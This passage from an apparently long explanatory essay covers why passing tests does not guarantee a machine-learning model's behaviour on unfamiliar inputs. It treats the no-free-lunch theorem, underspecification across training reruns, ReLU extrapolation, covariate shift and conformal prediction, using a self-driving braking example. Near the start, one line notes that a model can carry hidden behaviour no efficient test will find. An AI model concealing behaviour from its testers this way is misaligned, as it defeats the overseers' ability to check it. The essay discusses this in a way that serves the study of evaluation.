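(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

In the worst case, a system's failures are scattered so that every input is equally likely to hit one. Each input then has a probability ε of exposing a failure, and the probability that m inputs expose at least one is at most mε. But failures scattered this way are as rare in deployment as in the test, so a good and a bad system differ in risk by about εL, instead of the earlier δL.

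With the same numbers as before, the bound is about 0.002 percentage points, roughly 1/2,000 of the bound for random sampling. Choosing inputs can still help if failures cluster in a region that the tester can name, because a few well-chosen inputs may show whether the model fails there. For example, one winter's drive in Norway would distinguish A from B.

Results from cryptography show that, under standard assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. Whether a search works therefore depends on how the failures are arranged and what the tester knows about them, and the formula for chosen inputs doesn't account for either factor.

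### The no-free-lunch theorem

The argument about A and B shows that at least one bad system fits the results, but not how many of the possibilities are bad. David Wolpert attempted to count them in his *no-free-lunch theorem*, which concerns training.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a theorem about *off-training-set error*, the expected error on inputs that did not appear in the training data. Roughly, for any two learning methods, there are as many possible tasks on which the first has the lower off-training-set error as tasks on which the second does. A "task" is a complete list of right answers.

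Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six of the kinds and wants a learning method to predict whether the other two are tasty. Suppose the method predicts that the seventh kind is not tasty and the eighth is. The six tasted kinds leave four possibilities open:

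| Seventh kind | Eighth kind | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Not tasty | Tasty | 0 |
| Not tasty | Not tasty | 1 |
| Tasty | Tasty | 1 |
| Tasty | Not tasty | 2 |

The average is one mistake in two predictions, the same as from tossing a coin. Any other pair of predictions gives the same average, because it only changes which row has no mistakes. The taste of the first six kinds makes no difference either. The general proof in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) pairs every set of answers on which a method does well outside its training data with an inverse set on which it does correspondingly badly.

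In *cross-validation*, a developer repeatedly holds out part of the data and picks the method that predicts the held-out part best. The theorem implies that a developer who instead picked the method that predicts it worst ("anti-cross-validation") would do equally well on inputs outside the data, averaged over all possible tasks. Wolpert also concluded that even a large training set, a low error on it and a method of limited complexity do not together imply that the error on inputs outside the training set is probably small.

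The equality holds when each answer is scored as simply right or wrong (the 0-or-1 loss), but Wolpert found that under other losses, such as squared error, some methods do better than others on average. If the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a method that always answers "one half" has an average squared error of 1/4, while a method that always answers "one" has 1/2. The first method has the lower error because it hedges, even though it has learned nothing about the task.

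### The objection that the world has structure

The obvious objection is that the theorem averages over all possible tasks, and most of them are nothing like the tasks people care about. Giving every list of answers equal weight amounts to assuming that the answer for each new input is decided by a separate coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who pointed out in 1995 that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Unsurprisingly, all learning methods do equally badly in such a universe.

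There is good evidence that real-world data are structured rather than random. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. Random data hardly compress at all, and the chance that a random string of zeros and ones can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including two standard image collections, and most of these labels compressed far more than random labels would.

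They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, which is an example of inductive bias. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can produce. Untrained language models with random weights had a similar preference. Networks designed for images could compress the labels in tables about airline delays or clicks on advertisements, even though these tables have no spatial structure. If real tasks tend to be simple and networks tend to find simple solutions, the average over all possible tasks is a poor guide to how well networks will do.

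Wolpert has two replies. The first is that he never claimed that the world is uniform. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing methods without assumptions about the world. The second reply, which matters more here, is that showing that real tasks are not uniformly distributed does not show which learning method suits them, because performance depends on how well the method matches the tasks that actually occur. Wolpert had already argued in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who trusts a model because it fits its training set is relying on an assumption about the physical universe.

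Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert asks too much when he demands that users of a method justify their assumptions while he takes his own uniform average for granted. They keep a weaker claim that needs no average: any method that works from data alone does badly on some task on which another method does well. This shows that no method can succeed on every task without assumptions, but it doesn't show that all methods are equal.

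### What survives for regions without data

The theorem does not undermine ordinary testing. *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) finds that the theorem's negative conclusion no longer follows if the training distribution overlaps with the distribution used to measure the error. This requires no appeal to simplicity and no assumption about the right answers. It holds even when the input space is so large that inputs almost never repeat, as long as a repeat is possible in principle.

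A short calculation shows why. Let s be the total probability of the inputs already seen. The unseen inputs make up the remaining 1 − s, and even if they account for all the errors,

error on unseen inputs ≤ risk / (1 − s).

With camera images, s is close to zero, so the error on new images from the same source can be only slightly higher than the ordinary risk. The zero-failure bound limits that risk whatever the right answers are.

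Wolpert argues that such bounds don't justify conclusions about unseen inputs. The bounds hold the right answers fixed and average over the samples one might have drawn, whereas a developer has one particular sample and doesn't know the remaining answers. The bounds and Wolpert's objection are compatible. If coin tosses decided the right answers, a model would have a 1 in 2^3000 chance of passing a fresh test of 3,000 different scenes. The bound correctly implies that bad models almost never pass, but one that did would have been lucky and would still get half of all new scenes wrong. Wolpert's objection matters only to someone who takes this possibility seriously enough to believe that a passing model was lucky rather than good.

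The company's recordings contain no snowy scenes, so the calculation with s does not help here, because it compares seen and unseen inputs from a single distribution. That leaves the argument from structure, which has some force. People keep roughly the same shape in winter, and a model that has learned that shape may well recognise it against snow.

But the evidence for structure mostly concerns new examples from the same source as the training data. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a method cannot learn and out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that a preference for simplicity works well on all structured tasks under reasonable assumptions. Part of their result is that selecting the training data at random helps. A company that records only in a region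 without snow has not selected at random from the scenes its cars will encounter.

Assuming that the model learned a simple rule does not show that it will work in snow either. "Brake for anything shaped like a person" and "brake for anything that stands out against dark asphalt" are both simple, and both might work on every scene the company recorded, but the second could fail on a white road. To expect good behaviour in snow, the company has to assume that its model learned something like the first rule. If both rules would have passed all 3,000 scenes, the model's success on them is no evidence for that assumption.

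## Why minimising training loss leaves other behaviour undetermined

Minimising the loss on snowless recordings also does not determine which of those two braking rules the model learns. The training loss is an average over the recorded scenes, so a snowy scene outside the recordings does not affect it. The model's answer to that scene can change from right to wrong without changing the loss.

Training still affects what the model does in snow, but only as a side effect. In *gradient descent*, the usual training method, a program calculates each weight's *gradient*, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the same weights process every image, a step that improves the model's answer to a recorded scene can also improve or worsen its answer to a snowy one.

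### A network with one free weight

A neural network consists of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero. This operation is known as ReLU: ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A toy network with two such units and two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, shows how a weight can escape training altogether:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

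h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ + w × h₂

Suppose that w is the only weight left to train, that x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 0.5 in all the data, and that h₁ is the right answer there. Since x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 1 in the data, h₂ is always zero. The output is then simply h₁, and the training loss is zero for every value of w. A held-out test on the same kind of data gives a perfect score for every value too. Elsewhere the value can matter a great deal:

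| Input (x₁, x₂) | In the data? | Output if w = −2 | Output if w = 0 | Output if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1) | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0) | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | No | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| (1, 1) | No | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Gradient descent leaves w at its starting value, because each example's contribution to the gradient of w is a multiple of h₂, which is zero for every training example. Developers usually start weights at random numbers, so the output at (1, 1) is whatever random number w started at.

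Many developers also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Nothing opposes the shrinkage here, so w drifts towards zero. If w starts at 0.7 and shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step, it will be about 0.26 after 100,000 steps. With enough steps, every training run ends near w = 0, wherever it started. The model's answer at (1, 1) is then right only if the rule from the data also holds there. The runs agree with one another in either case, even though no data point affected w.

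The output can be determined even for an input outside the data. At (0.9, 0), for example, h₂ is zero, as it is on the data, so the output does not depend on w. The data cover a quarter of the square of inputs between 0 and 1. In another quarter w makes no difference, and it affects the output only in the remaining half.

A few examples from the missing region would give w a gradient, but possibly a weak one. Suppose one training input in 10,000 is (1, 1), with 1 as the right answer. Under squared error this adds (w − 1)²/10,000 to the training loss, so an error of 1 raises the loss by only 0.0001. If weight decay adds a penalty of 0.00005 × w², training settles at w = 2/3, a third short of the right answer.

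In real networks, few units are silent on all the data. More often, the data determine some combination of weights but not the individual weights. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. A β of 1.25 with a D of one day gives a rate of 0.25, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of ten days. But the first epidemic peaks with about 2% of the population infected, and the second with about 36%. When they fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, different starting values for D produced very different forecasts.

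### Same score, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same risk under the training distribution. Reruns of such a procedure can learn to rely on different features. They distinguish this from cases in which every run learns the same misleading pattern from the data. One skin-cancer model, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so using them lowered the loss, and we would expect any rerun to rely on them too.

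To look for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Only the random seed changed, which is the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. They also took a larger model that had already learned from a collection of some 300 million images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. They then tested all the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted copies, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. This table gives the average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across runs in percentage points:

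| Test images | 50 smaller models | 30 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |

The reruns had nearly identical scores on ordinary photographs, but under some distortions their scores varied about 20 times as widely. A rerun's ordinary score also hardly predicted how well it would do on distorted photographs compared with the others. On average, a pair of the smaller models disagreed on about 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

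Still, the spread between seeds is small compared with the overall drop. All 50 smaller models did badly on pixelated photographs, and the seed only determined whether they scored nearer 17% or 22%. As with weight decay in the toy network, agreement between reruns does not mean that the data determined the behaviour, because the runs also share an architecture and a training method. D'Amour and colleagues regard retraining with new seeds as a conservative check that reveals only some of the models that would fit the data.

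D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in systems closer to practical use. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina performed about equally well on the standard test, but their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Scores vary more by chance on a small test, and there were only 287 of these pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test. The researchers checked for this and found that chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

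In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave a more dramatic example using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

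McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the 100 copies relied on grammar or on a shortcut. A model can get many ordinary examples right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies scored from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Someone with only the ordinary test could not have told the worst copy from the best.

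Some of the variation in such experiments comes from testing on a finite set of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller size, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the models' true accuracies was only 0.21. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller size, so the 1.2-point range in their ordinary scores may mean very little, but the gap between 0% and 66% on one kind of sentence is too large to be explained by the finite test set.

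Juneja and colleagues later sorted the 100 copies by whether low-loss paths connect their weights, as described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). The two resulting groups almost matched the split between copies that relied on grammar and copies that relied on shared words. Training had evidently led to two distinct kinds of solution with about the same loss.

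These experiments show that models with near-identical scores can behave very differently. The models were very small by present standards, so the experiments don't show how large the differences are in current language models. Even among these small models, the 100 copies in McCoy and colleagues' grammar test behaved fairly consistently in five of its six main categories.

### Close to the data and between data points

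A region without data can lie between nearby training inputs. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small networks on a task with only two inputs, 0 and 1, where the correct output was the same as the input. All the networks learned both answers, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 varied with the random seed. When Müller and colleagues added a little noise to the training inputs, which spread the data into the gap, the networks became much more consistent there.

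They explain the result with a formula. A model trained to predict probabilities approaches, with enough data and a suitable network, the true probability of each answer y given the input x:

p(y|x) = p(x, y)/p(x).

If the training distribution never produces x, both p(x, y) and p(x) are zero. The formula then gives 0/0, so training has no definite value to approach.

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, prove that a network can be correct on all its training and test data and still be unstable. For a large family of tasks, there is a network that answers every example correctly but changes its answer on nearly half of them after an arbitrarily small change to the input. With 3,000 examples in total, this almost certainly happens on at least 45% of them. Even a random small change flips the answer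 on these unstable examples with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of values in the input.

Bastounis and colleagues show that a stable network with the same architecture can also get perfect scores on the same data. Its weights can be almost identical to those of the unstable network. Keeping the weights small doesn't remove the problem, so weight decay offers no general protection.

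The proof places many data points exactly on the boundary between two answers. The network gets these points right but not the inputs around them. The proof shows that such networks can exist under specially constructed distributions, but not how often training produces them. Even so, it means that zero error on any number of training and test examples cannot by itself guarantee stability around them. Bastounis and colleagues suggest training on slightly altered copies of each example, but checking all possible alterations may be infeasible when inputs consist of many numbers.

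### Far from the data

We know more from theory about the general form of a network's behaviour far from its training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of plain ReLU networks soon become linear along straight paths away from the training data. In experiments, a linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions along each path. Xu and colleagues proved that the outputs become linear in a simplified case, an infinitely wide two-layer network, and observed the same pattern in ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

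The toy network behaves this way too. Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its output is zero until (0.5, 0.5) and then follows a straight line whose slope depends on w. We can know that the output will be a straight line after that point without knowing its slope.

Plain ReLU networks therefore fail outside their data on most curved relationships. Xu and colleagues tried squares, cosines and square roots, among others. When the right answer was a straight-line function of the inputs, the networks did well far from the data, provided the training inputs extended in every direction. They did much worse if one input had been constant throughout training. In snowless recordings, the presence of snow is such a constant. Xu and colleagues mention pictures in which camels appear only in deserts, so no picture shows a camel against another background.

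Classifiers also convert their scores for each possible answer into probabilities, the highest of which is the model's confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if one multiplies almost any input by larger and larger numbers, a ReLU classifier's confidence in some answer approaches 100%. This happens because, once the multiplier is large enough, each score changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows. If the rates differ, the gap between the highest score and the others eventually grows without limit. With two possible answers, a gap of 5 is enough for a confidence of over 99%.

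Experiments with images often show the opposite. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, across eight datasets, models' predictions usually moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. That constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this means giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training examples.

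Kang and colleagues traced this to how signals pass through the networks. Each layer's weights respond strongly to the patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce patterns that match the weights less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds, which after training combine to give something close to the best constant prediction.

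The two findings are consistent because they concern different kinds of input outside the data. A simplified braking model might detect one feature, a, and brake according to the score 5a − 1. In training, a is about 1 when there is a pedestrian and −1 when there is none, so the model's confidence that it should brake is about 98% with a pedestrian and 0.2% without. An input with none of the familiar patterns gives an a near 0, which leaves only the constant −1 and a confidence of about 27%. Kang and colleagues studied this kind of input. Multiplying the input values of a pedestrian scene by ten instead raises a to 10 and the score to 49, so the confidence is practically 100%, as Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts.

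Images don't normally allow the second kind of change, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, and Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size. But deliberate manipulation can still produce high confidence within these limits. Kang and colleagues found that images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photos of faces also moved an age-estimation model's predictions away from the constant, towards higher ages, possibly because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles.

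A constant prediction is not necessarily safe, either. If 5% of the company's recorded scenes called for braking, the model would always predict a 5% chance that braking is right, and a car that brakes only when that chance is above 50% would drive on. Developers can choose a training task whose constant prediction is safer. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a model could name one of ten kinds of object for a reward of 1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. Naming an object regardless of the picture gives an average reward of −3.5, which is worse than abstaining, so a model trained to predict rewards abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures never abstained.

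### Inductive bias as a reply

In practice, the architecture and the training method exclude most of the ways a network could behave where it has no data, and the behaviour they favour is often right. For example, the detectors mentioned earlier found cars in snow without any snowy training data. This preference among functions that fit the training data equally well is the model's *inductive bias*.

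Sometimes developers can build in the bias they need. Xu and colleagues also studied *graph neural networks*, which process maps of points and connections, on tasks such as finding the shortest route. The shortest distance to a town can be found by adding each neighbouring town's distance from the start to the length of the road between the two towns, then taking the smallest total. If the architecture already takes the smallest total, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is a straight-line function and carries over to larger numbers. Networks designed this way predicted well on maps with sizes, structures and road lengths that were not in the training data. If the architecture adds the totals up instead, the trained part has to imitate taking a minimum, and may do so only within the range of the data. This approach therefore depends on developers knowing what form the solution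 takes.

Combining familiar patterns can also produce correct behaviour on new ones. Müller and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict points on a curve from other points on it. The training curves came from two groups, waves and sloping straight lines. When the models received points from a slightly sloping wave, which belonged to neither group, they predicted its shape well. An ideal statistician who considered only the two groups would have done the same, by averaging the waves and lines that fit the points.

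As more points come in, such an average concentrates on a single candidate, even if no candidate is right. Müller and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a statistician who believes it lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time. After a few tosses the statistician's average is close to the true 50%, but after many it settles on 60%. The researchers' sloping-wave predictions also started well and got worse with more points.

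Training on much larger collections leaves fewer regions without data and seems to produce features that carry over better to unfamiliar inputs. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, a model that had already learned from 300 million images correctly classified 55.5% of the pixelated photographs, against 19.7% for the smaller model. Two copies of the larger model disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet pictures, while two copies of the smaller one disagreed on half. The larger model also had a different architecture, so the extra data may not be the only cause. Its scores on pictures with altered contrast varied more between runs than the smaller model's did.

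These two benefits are often hard to tell apart in language models trained on much of the web, because a correct answer to an apparently new question may come from a general rule the model found or from something similar in its training data. The difference is easier to see in small models whose training data is known. For instance, the addition models in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) learned two-digit sums but failed on three-digit ones.

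Inductive bias can thus make a model behave correctly on inputs where the training loss does not constrain it. But, as with the two braking rules, a low loss is not evidence that the bias has done so.

### Is every new input outside the data?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that the ordinary distinction between familiar and unfamiliar inputs breaks down in high dimensions. The paper defines the distinction using the *convex hull* of the training inputs, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For nails in a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates if a new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates if it lies outside.

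With two measurements per input, a moderate sample soon fills most of the hull's final area. With many measurements it doesn't. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the sample has more than about

2^(d/2)/d

points. For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel and colour. Balestriero and colleagues found the same trend in real images, where the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero as they used more pixels.

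Most test images lie outside the hull even when it is built from the features a network extracts instead of from pixels, unless very few features are used. Balestriero and colleagues took 512 features from a trained image network. With 10 of them, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, only 14% of handwritten digits and at most 1% of photographs did. Networks classify such images very well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull is weak evidence that a model will fail.

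If "outside the data" meant outside the convex hull of the training points, it would cover nearly every input in an ordinary held-out test. The claim that tests show nothing about such inputs would then be false, because a random test bounds the failure rate on new scenes from the same source. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that learning in high dimensions requires extrapolation in this sense even when training and test data come from the same distribution. The same thing can happen in two dimensions. If all points come from the edge of a circle, each new point lies outside the convex hull of the earlier ones, however many there are, even though it comes from the same distribution.

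Whether an input lies inside the hull is not a reliable guide to whether training determines the network's output for it. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, the training inputs were 0 and 1, and the 100 networks disagreed about 0.5, which is in the middle of the hull. In the toy network, (0.9, 0) lies well outside the hull, but its output doesn't depend on w.

Distance from the hull may still be informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test images in its authors' earlier experiments lay outside the training hull, but only to a limited extent. Engineers who use a learned model inside an optimisation program also need some boundary, or the program may pick a solution where the model is badly wrong. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes a compromise, which is to enlarge the hull and restrict the search to the enlarged version. *Modeling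 Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that the hull itself becomes useless as a test once the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples.

The earlier definition, based on probability, works better for statistical testing. A new scene from the company's own region and a snowy scene both lie outside the hull of its recordings, but only the first could have come from the test distribution.

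## When test results carry over to a new distribution

A test that includes a few snowy scenes can support a claim about how the cars will perform on Norwegian roads, where snow is much more common, if two assumptions hold. Every kind of scene the cars will meet must have had some chance of entering the test, and the right decision in a given scene must be the same in both places. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* for a distribution shift that changes how often inputs appear but not their right answers.

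### Overlap between test and use

The *density ratio* of an input is how many times more probable it is in deployment than in the test. Suppose that no input has a density ratio above B. Each input then contributes at most B times as much to the deployment risk as to the test risk, so

deployment risk ≤ B × test risk.

In the braking example, a clean test bounds the failure rate at 0.1%, and 20% of scenes in use are snowy. If 2% of the test distribution is snowy, snow is ten times as common in use, and the deployment risk is at most 1%. A model that fails on 5% of snowy scenes and nowhere else would reach this limit exactly. The bound loosens quickly as snow becomes rarer in the test:

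| Snow in the test distribution | B | Bound on deployment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 200%, which is no limit at all |
| None | No finite value | None |

With 0.1% snow, the bound already allows for a model that never brakes in snow.

B depends on the worst-represented kind of scene, so sorting scenes into "snow" and "no snow" may be too coarse. If the test included only light snow and Norwegian drivers also drive through blizzards, B has no finite value, no matter how many streets with light snow the company filmed. The bound can also fail if the right answer for the same image changes. For example, a car has to brake earlier on black ice than on dry asphalt, but the two may look the same to the camera.

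### Testing a named region on purpose

The company can test snow directly by drawing 300 snowy scenes from Norwegian winter traffic. If the model handles all of them correctly, the zero-failure bound for snow is about 1%. Snow then adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the deployment risk, and the other 80% of scenes add at most 0.08 points, for a total of at most 0.28%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. A random test would need about 15,000 scenes to include 300 snowy ones if 2% of the test distribution were snowy, and about 3 million if the share were 0.01%.

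This only works once someone has identified the region to test. A company may think to test snow but not low sun on wet cobblestones. The 300 scenes also have to represent the snow the cars will drive in. If they all come from one January afternoon, they count as far fewer than 300 independent trials.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) suggests building tests of this kind into certification. Safety standards for cars and aircraft already sort systems into levels with different tolerable failure rates. Lohn would add grades of unfamiliarity, from "near-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution. Certifiers would estimate how often a system will encounter inputs of each grade and set a required performance for that grade. They may have to define the grades by judgement, since statistical distances between distributions may not be the most useful ones.

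### Reweighting the test results

If the company already has a mixed test, it can correct the average for the difference in frequencies. *Importance weighting* multiplies each loss by the density ratio w of its input:

(1/n) × [w(x₁) × loss₁ + … + w(xₙ) × lossₙ].

Say the test contains 60 snowy scenes and 2,940 others, and the model fails on three scenes in each group. The unweighted failure rate is 0.2%. Each snowy failure gets a weight of 10, and each other failure gets about 0.82 (80% divided by 98%). The weighted rate is 1.08%, which is the failure rate one would expect on Norwegian roads.

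With correct weights the estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off when snow is very rare in the test. Suppose the system that brakes everywhere except in snow is tested on a distribution with 0.01% snow. About 74% of random tests with 3,000 scenes contain no snow, and the weighted estimate is then zero. In a test with exactly one snowy scene, that scene has a weight of 2,000 and the estimate is 67%. The estimates average out to the true risk of 20% over many tests, but no single test gives an estimate close to 20%.

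The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced such weights in 2000 for training models. A model too simple to fit the whole input space will fit best where most of its training examples lie, and weighting shifts the best fit to where most of the new inputs lie. Shimodaira also found that full weighting can make the fit worse in small samples, because a few examples with large weights dominate the result. He proposed raising the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the weights less extreme.

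In practice, the density ratio of a camera image is unknown and has to be estimated, commonly by training a classifier to tell test images from deployment images. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and gives an image a 90% chance of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. This method requires deployment images but not labels for them. If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, they don't overlap in the features it uses, and the weights don't help.

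### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* changes what the model puts out. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The procedure has three steps:

1. The company sets aside 99 labelled scenes and gives each a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output. The score could be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
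2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new scene, the system lists every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the new scene comes from the same distribution, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places among the sorted scores. The list therefore includes the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, but a bad model produces longer lists.

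Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas extended the method to covariate shift in 2019. They weight each stored score by the density ratio of its scene and assign the new scene's own weight to an infinitely bad score. The threshold is the lowest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. If the new scene has more than 10% of the total weight, no finite threshold exists and the system lists every possible answer.

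With 3,000 stored scenes and snow in 2% of the test distribution, a new snowy scene carries about 0.3% of the weight, too little to matter much. If snow makes up only 0.01% of the test distribution and none of the stored scenes show it, the new scene carries about 45%, and the system lists both "brake" and "do not brake". This doesn't help a car decide whether to brake, but it correctly reflects how little the data can establish. The unweighted method would often have given a single answer.

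The 90% is also an average over all scenes. A system could reach it by being right 95% of the time on clear roads and 70% of the time in snow.

### Bounds from the distance between distributions

The methods so far need a density ratio for each input. Other results use a single number, the distance between two distributions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest version, in which a model's accuracy can differ between the two distributions by no more than that distance. One such distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. This distance is at least 20 percentage points between a test without snow and deployment with 20% snow.

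Shai Ben-David and colleagues refined this bound by ignoring differences that no model in a given family could react to. For every model f in the family,

deployment risk of f ≤ test risk of f + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree in the test and how often they disagree in deployment. The joint-error term λ is the lowest sum of test risk and deployment risk that any single model in the family can achieve.

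Suppose the family includes System A, which always brakes, and System B, which brakes except in snow. D is then at least 20 points, and the bound allows a risk of 20%, which is B's actual risk in use.

The company could make D smaller by choosing models that cannot react to snow, such as those that receive only the distance to the pedestrian. If distances have the same distribution in both places, D is zero. But suppose a car has to start braking 30 metres away on a dry road and 50 metres away on snow, and a tenth of pedestrians are between those distances. No model in the family can be right in both conditions, because none can tell them apart. The best model follows the dry-road rule and fails on 2% of scenes in use, so λ is 2%.

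The company can estimate D from unlabelled deployment images. To estimate λ, it would also need correct labels for those images, and with those labels it could measure its model's risk directly. Without them, it has to assume that λ is small.

A better training method would not remove the need for such assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál, 2010) considers a developer who has labelled data from one distribution and unlabelled data from another. It proves that no training method can guarantee a good model for the second distribution if either D or λ may be large, even when each input has the same right answer in both distributions. It also gives pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the labelled examples greatly improves the model on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

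Similarity between distributions can still help predict how well test results carry over. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) examines detectors of AI-written text. Detectors trained on one language model's output tended to recognise another's better when a simple classifier had trouble telling the two models' texts apart. For one group of language models, the correlation was 0.755.

### Accuracy on the line

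The distance bounds allow deployment accuracy to vary widely, but experiments often show a much tighter relationship. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on two distributions, the one it was trained on and a new one. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often lay close to a straight line. In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for:

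| New distribution | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photos, collected again in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photos, collected again in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras, models already trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

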